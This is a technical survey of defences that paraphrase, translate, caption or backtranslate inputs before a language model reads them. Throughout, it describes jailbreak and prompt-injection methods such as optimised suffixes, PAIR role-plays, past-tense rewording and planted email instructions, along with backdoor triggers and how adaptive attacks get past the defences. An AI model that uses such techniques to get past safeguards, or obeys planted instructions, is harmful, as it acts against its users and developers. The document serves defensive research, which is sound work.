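# Lossy translation of inputs as a defence for AI systems: paraphrase, backtranslation, repetition and captioning

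## What it means to translate an input before a model sees it

Lossy translation is a family of defences for AI systems in which a separate component re-expresses an input in another form, such as a paraphrase, a caption or a few extracted fields, and the AI model works from the new version. The defender does not try to decide whether the input is malicious. The translation is lossy because it roughly keeps the input's meaning but discards other detail, such as exact wording, unusual characters, pixel values and background noise. The defender hopes that the dangerous part of the input was in the discarded detail.

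Without the defence, the system returns M(x), where x is the input and M is the target model, the one that needs protection. With the defence, it returns M(T(x)), where T is the translator. The target model does not change, so a defender can put a translator in front of a commercial model whose parameters they cannot access. For instance, an assistant that sorts a company's incoming mail might receive only short paraphrases of the messages, written by a smaller model. Some designs give the target model both x and T(x), which is weaker because the original still reaches the model.

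### The attacks

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a user who is refused help making a weapon might ask again, claiming that the request is research for a thriller. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that a third party plants in content a model reads while working for someone else. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that a user wants summarised and that contains, below the pleasantries, an order to transfer money to a stranger's account.

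The two differ in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Attacker Moves Second*, the user works against the intent of the model's designer; in a prompt injection, an outsider works against the intent of the user. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces prompt injection to a basic property of language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel. Whoever can write the data can therefore try to write instructions. (NIST's vocabulary is wider than the one used here: it calls the third-party case "indirect" prompt injection and has a "direct" kind for instructions that the user types.)

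Adversarial perturbations are small changes to an image or a recording, computed so that a model gives the wrong output but a person notices little or nothing. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) shows a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, which a classifier labelled correctly with 99% confidence. After a faint change to the pixels, the same classifier labelled it a rock crab with 93% confidence. For sound, NIST cites work by Carlini and Wagner, who could alter a recording slightly so that a speech recogniser transcribed it as any text they chose.

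### Form and meaning

How well translation defends against an attack depends on whether the attack relies on the input's form or its meaning. A form-dependent attack works only with particular tokens (the word fragments a language model splits text into), pixels or sound samples, and fails when they change. A meaning-dependent attack relies on what the input says, so it still works after a faithful rewording.

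The best-known form-dependent attacks on language models are machine-optimised suffixes. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced GCG, a search method that finds strings that make a model comply with a forbidden request when an attacker appends them to it. Strings found on one model often worked on others. Most of them look like gibberish, and optimised gibberish breaks easily. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) found that removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of successful gibberish prompts, and changing two or more broke over 90%. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which the attacker changes only how the request is split into tokens and leaves its characters intact. Splitting the text again in the standard way would undo that attack.

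Attacks that depend on meaning have no comparable part for translation to break. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, call a jailbreak semantic if it reads as fluent, statistically ordinary language and contains no short run of tokens whose removal would neutralise it. The harmful part is the prompt's content, typically a role-play, an invented persona, a hypothetical scenario, or a goal spread over several harmless-looking turns. A competent paraphraser will preserve that content along with the rest of the prompt's meaning.

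Pratap and colleagues also describe the assumptions behind six published defences. One defence, semantic smoothing, makes several reworded copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the results. It depends on the assumption that rewording a prompt while preserving its meaning breaks the adversarial content and leaves ordinary requests usable. This is plausible for a gibberish suffix, but there is no obvious reason why it should hold for a persuasive story.

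Researchers more often classify jailbreaks as "token-level" or "prompt-level", as *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) does. This is nearly the same as the distinction between form-dependent and meaning-dependent attacks, but the labels describe how the attacker builds the prompt, and authors apply them differently. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability* classes prompts that language-model agents write and refine as prompt-level, whereas Pratap and colleagues class PAIR, which uses one language model to persuade another to comply, as token-level. A translator should be judged by whether the attack still works after a faithful rewording. The same test applies to images. A pixel perturbation is form-dependent, but a legible sentence in a photograph is meaning-dependent, and a system that transcribes the photograph will pass the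 sentence on.

### Blocking, training and translating

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested translation alongside two other broad strategies, detection and adversarial training, in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*.

A detector blocks inputs it classifies as malicious, so it can miss attacks or block harmless inputs. Jain and colleagues tried a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. It caught practically every optimised suffix but also flagged, on average, 6% to 9% of ordinary instructions, depending on the variant. In adversarial training, developers instead train the target model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. This requires access to the model's parameters, and the resistance may not extend to attacks missing from the training data.

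Neither strategy has held up well against determined attackers. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Of four detectors, three let through over 90% of the attacks and the fourth let through 71%. Developers had trained one model to resist injections and reported that attackers succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed test, but Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time. None of the twelve defences rewrites the input, so these results do not show how well translators would do. They are still a bad sign, because Nasr and colleagues attribute the detectors' failure to weaknesses that all neural networks share, and most translators are neural networks.

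A translation defence rewrites every input without first checking whether it is an attack, so it raises no false alarms but slightly alters every legitimate input. Gating combines translation with detection by applying the defence only to inputs that a detector has flagged. Jain and colleagues considered this the most realistic use of paraphrasing, because a false alarm then means the user's request is reworded instead of refused.

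### Measuring a defence

Judging a defence requires two measures, because either is misleading on its own. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Benign utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes with the defence on and no attack present. *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used test environment in which AI agents carry out office and banking tasks, reports both, as well as utility under attack. This is the share of attacked cases in which the agent still does the user's task and causes no harmful side effects.

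A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, and real defences can also make a system less useful while blocking attacks. In one experiment in *AutoDojo* (2026), a detector cut the success of a fixed set of attacks on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro to 0.0%, but benign utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. The loss of utility varies a good deal between defences. *CT0* (2026) compared guard models on the same 32 tasks. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 tasks and 16 of 64 attacks succeeded. With one guard, it completed 13 tasks and 4 attacks succeeded. With another, it completed 22 tasks and 2 attacks succeeded.

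Results also depend on what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access knows a component's parameters and can compute exactly how a change to the input affects the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Authors use "gray-box" for quite different situations in between, so it helps to check what each paper means by the term. A translation defence has two components, the translator and the target model, and the attacker's access to each can differ. An attacker may know everything about an openly published target model and nothing about the translator, or the reverse.

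An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or optimises with the defence in place. Against a translator, the attacker needs an x whose translation T(x) misleads M, rather than one that misleads M directly. Fixed collections of old attacks don't test this, so Nasr and colleagues regard low success rates on them as weak evidence of robustness. Adapting the attacks to the detector in *AutoDojo* raised their success rate from zero to 8.2%, which is higher than the fixed attacks' rate against the same model with no defence.

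### What goes in and what comes out

The main kinds of translation differ in their inputs and outputs, and so in what they throw away.

| What goes in | What comes out | Typical translator | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | Paraphraser, summariser, translation through another language | Exact wording and token boundaries |
| The target model's response | A prompt inferred from that response | Language model that guesses the request | Whatever the response does not reflect |
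| Image or sound | Text | Captioner, text recogniser, speech recogniser | Pixel values and sound samples |
| Document, web page or tool result | Fixed fields | Extractor that fills in a date, a number or one of five options | All text outside the fields |

Text-to-text defences can translate either the prompts that users type into a chatbot or the material that an agent gathers as it works. *INFUSE* (2026), a prompt injection benchmark, includes a defence for agents in which a paraphraser rewrites each substantial piece of natural language in the gathered material before the agent sees it.

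Translating a response into a prompt is less intuitive. The target model drafts an answer, the translator infers what request would have produced it, and the target model then receives the inferred request, in words that the attacker did not write. *MT-JailBench* (2026) sorts jailbreak defences into those that process the prompt before the target model runs and those that process the response afterwards, and this method does some of both.

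Text can also be translated into an image. Zhang and colleagues render all untrusted text as black letters on a white background before the model reads it, leaving the wording unchanged. Current models read such images well but are much less likely to follow instructions in them. When six models received one instruction as text and a conflicting one as an image, they followed the text between 2 and 300 times as often as the image. Under the strongest adaptive attacks, including those by paid human experts, rendering cut attack success on *AgentDojo* tasks from 97.6% to 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 83.3% to 31.0% for GPT-5.4 mini.

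The planted instruction depends on meaning, yet it is much less effective when the same words reach the model through another channel. This complicates the division between form and meaning. Zhang and colleagues think this happens because developers teach models to follow instructions almost entirely in text. In support, they found that further training on harmless instructions in image form weakened the effect, so the protection may disappear if training practices change.

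### Origins in image classification

The idea is older than today's language models. Dziugaite and colleagues reasoned that natural photographs occupy a small region of the space of all possible images, that an adversarial perturbation pushes a photograph out of that region, and that JPG compression might pull it back. After compression, the classifier again identified the lizard as an agama, with 96% confidence. Over a large test set, accuracy was 58% on clean images and 23% after the smallest perturbation. Compressing the perturbed images raised it to 48%. For the largest perturbation, compression raised accuracy only from 9% to 17%.

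As a control, they also took the changes that compression makes to an image, shuffled them to random positions, and added them to the perturbed image as noise. Accuracy was 7%, worse than with no defence. The improvement from compression therefore came from re-encoding the image in a form suited to natural images, not just from disturbing it.

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) set out the general form of the approach in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*. They wrote the defended classifier as h(g(x′)), equivalent to M(T(x)), where g transforms the perturbed image x′ and h classifies the result. They wanted g to remove the perturbation, keep enough information for a correct classification, and still work when the attacker knows something about the defence. One of their transformations, image quilting, rebuilds the image from small patches of clean photographs, so none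 of the attacker's pixels reach the classifier. Security engineers do something similar when they rebuild a suspicious file from permitted parts.

Other groups used generative models, which learn to produce new examples resembling their training data. In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) trained a generator G on clean images. For each input x, their system searches for the internal code z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖², the squared distance between the generated image and the input. It passes only G(z) to the classifier, which removes any perturbation that the generator cannot produce.

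Stronger attacks later defeated several of these image defences, but researchers also applied the idea to text. Jain and colleagues called paraphrasing the "natural analog" of passing an image through a generative model. They hoped that a paraphraser would accurately reproduce ordinary instructions but fail to reproduce an adversarial string. They also thought text might be easier to defend, because tokens, unlike pixel values, do not vary continuously, and because the GCG attack needed five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers.

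### How much to discard

*PixelDefend* (2017), another defence that cleans images with a generative model, has an adjustable limit on how much it can change any one pixel. If the limit is too low, the attack stays in, but raising it too far may change the meaning of the picture and, in the extreme, turns every input into the same highly probable image. With the limit used for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the defence lowered accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85% and raised accuracy under the strongest attack tested, with medium-sized perturbations, from 0% to 46%.

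Paraphrasers and captioners have no such simple setting, but the same limits apply to them. A translator that returns its input unchanged removes nothing, and one that returns the same sentence for every input stops every attack but also removes the information the task needs. Between these extremes, translation works to the extent that the attack and the legitimate task rely on different parts of the input. They usually do when the attack is a gibberish suffix or a pixel perturbation, but they may not when it is an instruction planted in an email, because a faithful summary could well include the instruction.

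## Paraphrasing a prompt or translating it through another language

The simplest translator for text is a second language model with a one-line instruction. Jain and colleagues gave each prompt to ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) with the instruction "paraphrase the following sentences:" and passed the result to the target model in place of the original. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to 0.7. The same prompt therefore yields a somewhat different paraphrase each time, and an attacker cannot know exactly which words will reach the target model. They also limited the paraphrase to 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words.

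Suppose a user sends a harmful request followed by 20 tokens of optimised gibberish. If the defence works, the paraphraser restates the request and drops the gibberish. The target model then receives an ordinary harmful request, and whether it refuses depends on its training.

### Results against optimised suffixes

Jain and colleagues optimised their GCG suffixes on two small open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, using about half a million model evaluations. They did not adapt the suffixes to the paraphraser. They tested the defence on both models and on Alpaca-7B. The figures are attack success rates.

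| Target model | Suffix, no defence | Suffix, then paraphrase | Plain request, no suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed almost all of the increase in attack success caused by the adversarial suffix, and on Vicuna it never turned a failed attack into a successful one. Alpaca's compliance stayed high after paraphrasing because the model already complied with 95% of the harmful requests without an attack. The suffix had added only one percentage point, so there was little for paraphrasing to remove.

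Alpaca's rate even fell slightly below its rate for plain requests, because ChatGPT sometimes recognised harmful requests and returned an apology instead of a paraphrase. Jain and colleagues saw this as a possible second benefit, since an attacker must then get past the safety training of both models. But this benefit comes from detecting harmful requests, so it presumably also brings false alarms.

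The defence also made answers to ordinary instructions worse. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, performance dropped by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. Jain and colleagues suspected that one cause was that ChatGPT, in rare cases, answered the instruction instead of rewording it. Vicuna then received that answer as its prompt and replied by thanking the user for the information. Jain and colleagues expected bigger losses on prompts that contain worked examples for the model to imitate.

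Later experiments found other ways a paraphraser can fail. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given a paraphrasing prompt recommended in earlier work, kept returning a stock sentence about the date of its training data, so the researchers had to write a new prompt. In *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks*, Yung, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 sometimes returned the original text unchanged. This is the most dangerous error, because the attack arrives intact and nothing looks wrong. They checked their paraphrases by hand, which is not practical in a deployed system. The version of the defence in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), which uses gpt-4o-mini and a 256-token limit, refuses the request if the paraphraser returns an error or an empty text, but this would not catch a copied prompt. An attacker may also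 cause the copying deliberately, as Jain and colleagues did with a paraphraser whose parameters they knew.

### Splitting the same text into different tokens

Retokenisation, the mildest form of the same idea, keeps every character of the prompt and changes only how the text is divided into tokens. Many language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges common adjacent pairs, so that "studying" can end up as one token. BPE-dropout skips a random share of these merges, so the model might receive the same word as "study" and "ing". Jain and colleagues hoped this would disrupt optimised suffixes. They expected models to still understand ordinary text, because they have already seen broken words in training data full of misspellings.

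Skipping merges worked much less well than paraphrasing. At the best setting found, which skipped 40% of merges, attack success fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but did not fall on a third model, Falcon-7B. The quality of ordinary answers still suffered. Vicuna's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 54.4% to 47.6%, and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%.

Skipping merges also weakened the models' refusals. Vicuna complied with 6% of plain harmful requests under normal tokenisation and 11% with dropout. Jain and colleagues concluded that safety training had taught the models to refuse normally tokenised requests but not the same requests split into fragments. The attack in *Adversarial Tokenization* exploits this weakness and got past the refusals of three models about as well as established jailbreaks did. A defender who splits prompts at random could accidentally produce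 a split that gets past a model's refusals.

Jain and colleagues suggested using BPE-dropout during training as well, so that models learn to refuse however the text is split. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) tested a related idea by fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter Llama model on randomly split text. Fine-tuning made the model more accurate on language tasks when the experimenters or an adversary split the text in unusual ways. This makes the suggestion more plausible, although the result concerns accuracy rather than refusal.

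### Round trips through other languages

Round-trip translation means translating a prompt into another language and back. Yung and colleagues used Google Translate to translate each prompt through three languages in turn, then back into English. They chose languages outside the Indo-European family, to which English belongs.

Unlike Jain and colleagues, they wanted to stop fluent, persuasive jailbreaks, chiefly those from PAIR, so there was no gibberish to destroy. They hypothesised that translation replaces specific or roundabout wording with common terms, which makes a disguised request easier for the target model to recognise. In their example, translation turned "driving while under the influence" into "drunk driving", and ChatGPT then refused a request it had previously fulfilled. Across 200 PAIR prompts, the translated versions were 6% to 7% shorter and contained almost 20% fewer words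 outside a standard list of 3,000 common English words.

On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded 98% of the time without the defence. Translating the prompt into one randomly chosen language and back cut this to 52%, and using three random languages cut it to about 31%. Three non-Indo-European languages cut it to 26%, which was as good as five random ones. Across Vicuna, GPT-4, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, the three-language version stopped about 70% of the attacks that had previously worked. It stopped a similar share of GCG attacks on Vicuna, and 40% of attacks from MathAttack, which changes words in maths problems so that models get them wrong. Asking GPT-4 to paraphrase the prompt, substitute synonyms or rewrite it in the passive voice was 10 to 30 percentage points less effective against PAIR.

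These are surprisingly good results against attacks that depend on meaning. This may be partly because PAIR rewrites a prompt until one version succeeds. Its successful prompts probably owe something to lucky wording, so almost any rewording would make them less effective. An attacker who ran PAIR with the translation in place would select for wordings that still work after translation, but Yung and colleagues did not test this.

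Translation also damaged legitimate prompts. GPT-4 solved 435 of 500 school maths problems (87%) in their original wording and 357 (71%) after the round trip. Yung and colleagues describe this impact as low. Maths problems are a severe test because one mistranslated quantity makes the answer wrong, but a loss of that size would rule out the defence for many applications.

*AdvBDGen* (2024) tested round-trip translation against backdoors. In a backdoor attack, an attacker corrupts a model's training data so that a trigger in the prompt later sets off bad behaviour. Rare words are poor triggers against this defence because they can be lost in translation. Triggers made of an ordinary phrase, or encoded in how a prompt is phrased, largely survived round trips through French, Russian and Spanish. These are all Indo-European languages, so the test was easier for the attacker than Yung and colleagues'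 test, but an ordinary phrase would probably survive a longer chain of translations too.

Some of the protection may come from bad translation. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) studied jailbreaks in languages with little training data, where the target model receives the foreign text directly. It found that translating a harmful prompt into such a language is no longer an effective jailbreak by itself. But when human translators replaced Google Translate in multi-turn attacks, success rates rose by 28.6% in isiXhosa and 30.6% in isiZulu, so the machine translations had been weakening the attacks. If the same is true of round-trip translation, better translation software would preserve both legitimate prompts and attacks more faithfully.

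### Several paraphrases and a vote

A single paraphrase may keep the attack or ruin a legitimate prompt. Smoothing defences reduce this risk by voting over several altered copies of the prompt. SmoothLLM, an early example, changes random characters in each copy. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) introduced semantic smoothing, which rewords each copy instead, in a system called SemanticSmooth.

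The system makes N versions of the prompt, and the target model answers each one. Another language model judges whether each answer is a refusal or compliance, and the system gives the user a randomly chosen answer from the majority. Ji and colleagues tried seven kinds of rewriting: correcting spelling, putting verbs into the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating into French, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting as a structured document. They also trained a small network to choose among the seven for each prompt.

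The tests used 50 harmful requests per attack, so each request accounts for two percentage points. The attacks were GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which refines hand-written jailbreaks by a process modelled on natural selection. The attackers prepared their prompts against the undefended model. The results for Vicuna-13B follow, with the AlpacaEval win rate measuring quality on ordinary prompts.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | AlpacaEval |
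|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86.9% |
| One paraphrase, as in Jain and colleagues | 20% | 36% | 50% | 72.2% |
| Vote over paraphrases | 12% | 40% | 52% | 76.0% |
| Vote over summaries | 4% | 28% | 28% | 63.1% |
| Vote, with rewriting chosen by the network | 2% | 20% | 26% | 84.4% |

Taking a majority vote over several paraphrases, instead of using one, helped against GCG but not against the two attacks written in fluent English. This may be because a vote amplifies whatever usually happens to a single paraphrase. Suppose that an attack survives each of seven paraphrases with probability 0.3, independently of the others. It then survives in at least four of them, and so wins the vote, about 13% of the time. If the probability is 0.1, the attack wins only 0.3% of the time. Voting helps the attacker when the probability is above one half. At 0.7, for example, the attack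 wins 87% of the time.

Independence between the copies matters just as much, because a vote over seven copies is no better than a single copy if all seven succeed or fail together. Paraphrasing a gibberish suffix is haphazard, and each attempt may garble it differently. But every competent paraphrase of a persuasive story preserves the story, so those copies tend to succeed or fail together.

Summaries did better against fluent attacks because they discard more. In one example from Ji and colleagues, the summary leaves out sentences establishing that crime is legal in the request's fictional world. Discarding more also made summaries the most damaging type of rewriting in the table for ordinary prompts.

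The trained network appears to avoid this trade-off, with low attack success and little loss of quality. It mostly summarised or reformatted attacks, while for harmless prompts it mostly corrected spelling or switched to the past tense, both of which change little. In effect, it detects suspicious prompts and rewrites them more aggressively. Ji and colleagues trained it partly on GCG and PAIR prompts, though not the ones in the test, so it had an advantage against two of the three attacks. When they ran PAIR directly against the defended system, it succeeded on 34% of requests, compared with 76% with no defence. With a single paraphrase as the defence, PAIR succeeded on 70%, so that defence lost most of the protection shown in the table.

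Ji and colleagues also had Vicuna paraphrase 100 prompts with gibberish GCG suffixes. It dropped the suffix in only 17 of them and turned it into a readable instruction in the other 83, such as a demand for a particular output format, a programming language or a cheerful tone. Human evaluators who saw a response and two such paraphrases picked the one that matched the response 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The suffixes therefore seem to mean something to the model, and a paraphraser can express that meaning in plain English instead of removing it. Paraphrasing still stopped most of the attacks, perhaps because safety training covers the readable versions better.

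### Voting when the meaning carries the attack

In 2026 Pratap and colleagues tested semantic smoothing on attacks chosen because they depend on meaning. They collected 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources and tested them on six open models, including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and Granite 4.1, using seven rewordings of each prompt. They predicted beforehand that the defence would not lower attack success, and that the seven rewordings of a prompt would tend either to all jailbreak the model or to all fail.

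Both predictions held. Average attack success was 13.3% without the defence and 16.0% with it. Four of the models refused every prompt without the defence, and attack success on them stayed at or near zero with it. Success rose from 24% to 32% on Phi-4 and from 56% to 62.5% on Granite. With 100 to 200 trials per model, increases of this size could be due to chance, but the results showed no sign of the reduction that the defence is meant to produce.

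The same study tested self-denoised smoothing, a method related to paraphrasing that hides 30% of the tokens and asks the model to fill the gaps fluently. The attack success rate fell from 56% to 28% on Granite but rose from 24% to 36% on Phi-4. Pratap and colleagues point out that the most natural way to complete a role-play prompt with missing words is to restore the role-play.

Rewording can even help an attacker. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) asked models how people used to do harmful things instead of how to do them. On GPT-4o, success rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% when they allowed 20 past-tense versions of each request. One of SemanticSmooth's seven rewritings also puts verbs into the past tense. A defence doesn't try 20 versions and keep the most harmful answer, so its risk is far smaller than 88% suggests,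 but it can still reword a request into a form that safety training didn't cover. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that adding past-tense examples to GPT-3.5 Turbo's training fixed this weakness.

Results also vary widely between attacks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, tested the summarising version of SemanticSmooth on two models that accept text and images, using eleven attacks that disguise a request in forms such as code, formal logic and pictures. One attack presents the request as a program for the model to complete. The defence cut its success on Qwen2.5-VL from 59% to 2%, because a summary of a program can't be run, and the model discussed the code instead of following it. Another attack scatters the request across an image among distracting items. The defence rewrites only text, so it left the image unchanged, and the attack's success rose from 34% to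 51%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that voting may have caused the increase by revealing successes that a single query would have missed.

The main measure counts an attempt as successful if any of the eleven attacks works on a request, which is closer to what a persistent attacker would achieve. By that measure, the defence lowered attack success from 89% to 81% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 94% to 83% on InternVL3. Using ten summaries instead of five did not improve the result for Qwen2.5-VL, where attack success was 83%. Adding summaries averages out the effects of chance wording, which these attacks mostly did not depend on.

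Some smoothing defences have mathematical guarantees, but these rest on similar assumptions. SmoothLLM's guarantee applies if an attack stops working once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this all-or-nothing condition with a probabilistic one, estimated from how often real attacks still work after such changes. The new guarantee is more believable for suffix attacks, but it holds only for the kinds of attack used in the estimate. Neither guarantee covers a role-play prompt that is still intelligible with a tenth of its characters scrambled.

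### Rewording the question when the attack is in the image

Voting is more likely to work when the attacker does not control the text. *PDA* (Paraphrase-Decomposition-Aggregation), by Xu, Luo and Liu, defends models that answer questions about images against attackers who alter the pixels. It leaves the image unchanged and rewords the user's question. It writes five paraphrases, splits each into three simpler questions about visible facts, and takes a vote over the results. In one example, an altered photograph of a T-shirt made the model answer "jeans". Four of five reworded questions, such as one asking whether the picture mainly shows the chest or the legs, produced the right answer.

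The attack cut the accuracy of the model LLaVA-1.5-7B on a standard question-answering test from 86% to 45%, and the defence brought it back to 75%. On an image recognition test, the defence raised accuracy under attack from 25% to 57%. With SemanticSmooth's paraphrases, accuracy was only 45% and 28% on the same two tests. The attacker had computed the perturbation for one question, and it apparently still works on a close paraphrase because the wording is so similar.

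A variant that takes less compute uses looser rewordings that change the meaning but keep the same correct choice, such as replacing "T-shirt or jeans" with "upper wear or lower wear". Without any decomposition, it raised accuracy on the recognition test from 27% to 57%. A less faithful translation protects better here because the defender knows exactly what has to stay the same.

Attackers who optimised the image against many paraphrases and decompositions at once did only slightly more damage, leaving accuracy at 53% or above on recognition and 70% or above on questions. Xu and colleagues also tested commercial models on altered images made for LLaVA. With the defence, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 67% to 76% on recognition and from 81% to 90% on questions, and Claude and Gemini improved by 5 to 10 points. Some of these gains may come simply from asking more questions, because the defence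 also raised LLaVA's recognition accuracy on unaltered images, from 63% to 76%. The full system took 15.5 seconds per image, up from 4.5 without the defence, and the faster variant took 5.5.

### How much there is to remove on newer models

Jain and colleagues got their best results against optimised suffixes, which threaten recent large models less than they threatened Vicuna. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG succeeded 62.6% of the time on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 39.9% on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 4.0% on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B's rate was higher on requests for harmful code, at 12.3%.

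Suffixes also transfer less well than the early work suggested. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimised them on the small model Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven others. The suffixes succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and more than 20% on larger Qwen models. A paraphraser therefore has more attacks to block that would otherwise succeed when it protects a small open model, or one closely related to a model the attacker can download, than when it protects a leading commercial model.

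Low starting rates make any defence harder to assess. In *PandaGuard*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured jailbreaks on 49 models and found that defences as a group cut attack success by about a third to a half. But on Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, attack success was below 3% without any defence. In *SoK*, a review with its own experiments on Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a defence should be measured by its improvement over what the model already refuses, as in the last column of Jain and colleagues' results. They also found that a defended agent could give a safe final answer after unsafe steps in its planning, memory or tool use, which a test of the final answer alone would miss.

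## Inferring the prompt from the response, and asking the model to repeat itself

A paraphraser works on text that the attacker wrote, so a persuasive story tends to survive paraphrasing. Two defences from 2024 work on the target model's answer instead. In one, a second model guesses what request led to the answer, and the system checks whether the target refuses that request. In the other, the system asks the target to repeat its answer and treats failure as a sign that the answer is harmful.

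The argument for working from outputs is that an attacker can disguise a prompt much more easily than an answer. A prompt can contain any amount of gibberish or role-play as long as it works, but the answer has to contain what the attacker wanted in a usable form. The answer is also usually ordinary prose, which another model can read easily.

Both methods end in a decision to show the answer or refuse. This makes them detectors that use lossy translation, so they can raise false alarms. But a legitimate answer that passes the check reaches the user word for word.

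### Guessing the request behind an answer

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, proposed the first method. When a user sends a prompt S, the system takes up to four steps:

1. The target model answers S with O. If O is a refusal, the user gets a fixed refusal message and the process ends.
2. A second model, B, reads only O and infers a request S′ that could have produced it.
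3. The system checks how well S′ explains O. If the match is poor, the user gets O.
4. Otherwise, the target answers S′. If it refuses, the user gets the fixed refusal message. If it complies, the user gets O.

The refusal message is always the same, so an attacker can learn nothing from its wording. When several requests would fit an answer, B is instructed to choose the most harmful one.

In one example, the PAIR attack disguised a request for a plan to steal from a charity as a role-play about a criminal mastermind. A paraphrase kept the role-play, and GPT-3.5 complied. B inferred a bare request to steal from a high-value target from GPT-3.5's answer to the original prompt. This request no longer mentioned a charity, but it was still harmful enough that GPT-3.5 refused it.

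The name "backtranslation" is confusing because many authors also use it for round trips through another language. This method involves no second language, and the user never sees an answer to S′. Shen and colleagues mix up the two methods when they cite Wang and colleagues for a defence that "translates content across languages".

Step 3 exists because B sometimes guesses badly, and a bad guess that sounds harmful would make the system refuse a legitimate prompt. The check uses the target's own token probabilities:

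l = (1/N) Σ log P(Oᵢ | S′, O₁ … Oᵢ₋₁)

Here Oᵢ is the i-th token of the answer, and the sum runs over the first N = 150 tokens. A high l means the target could plausibly have written O in response to S′. Wang and colleagues discard S′ if l is below −2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token. On Vicuna-13B, this threshold raised the average quality of ordinary answers from 6.11 to 6.34 out of 10, and PAIR's success rate stayed at 6%. A stricter threshold of −1 raised quality to 6.40 but let through 10% of the attacks.

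Attackers may also be able to exploit the threshold. When the match is poor, the system returns the original answer unchecked, so an attacker would benefit from getting an answer that no plain request explains well. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

### Results and costs

The tests used 50 harmful requests and three target models. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna-13B, the least safety-trained of the three. In the "self-rating" defence, the target model rates how harmful its own answer is.

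| Attack | No defence | Paraphrase | Self-rating | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92% | 16% | 70% | 2% |
| AutoDAN | 96% | 70% | 88% | 4% |
| PAIR, prepared on the undefended model | 92% | 20% | 68% | 6% |
| PAIR, run against the defended system | 92% | 96% | 94% | 44% |

Backtranslation did best against every attack in the table, and the gap was widest for AutoDAN, whose fluent prompts mostly still worked after paraphrasing. It also cut the success rate of PAP, an attack that uses persuasion techniques, from 92% to 30% on GPT-3.5, while paraphrasing cut it only to 62%. Except in the PAP test, an attack counted as successful only if a GPT-4 judge gave the answer the maximum harmfulness rating. Partly harmful answers therefore counted as successful defences, which may make all the defences look somewhat better than they are.

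In the last row, PAIR could refine its prompts with each defence in place. Paraphrasing then gave no protection, and backtranslation let through 44% of attacks on Vicuna, 24% on GPT-3.5 and 6% on Llama 2. This ordering makes sense because backtranslation works only if the target refuses the inferred request, and Vicuna had the weakest safety training. PAIR ran only 20 parallel conversations of three rounds each, and a persistent attacker could try far more prompts.

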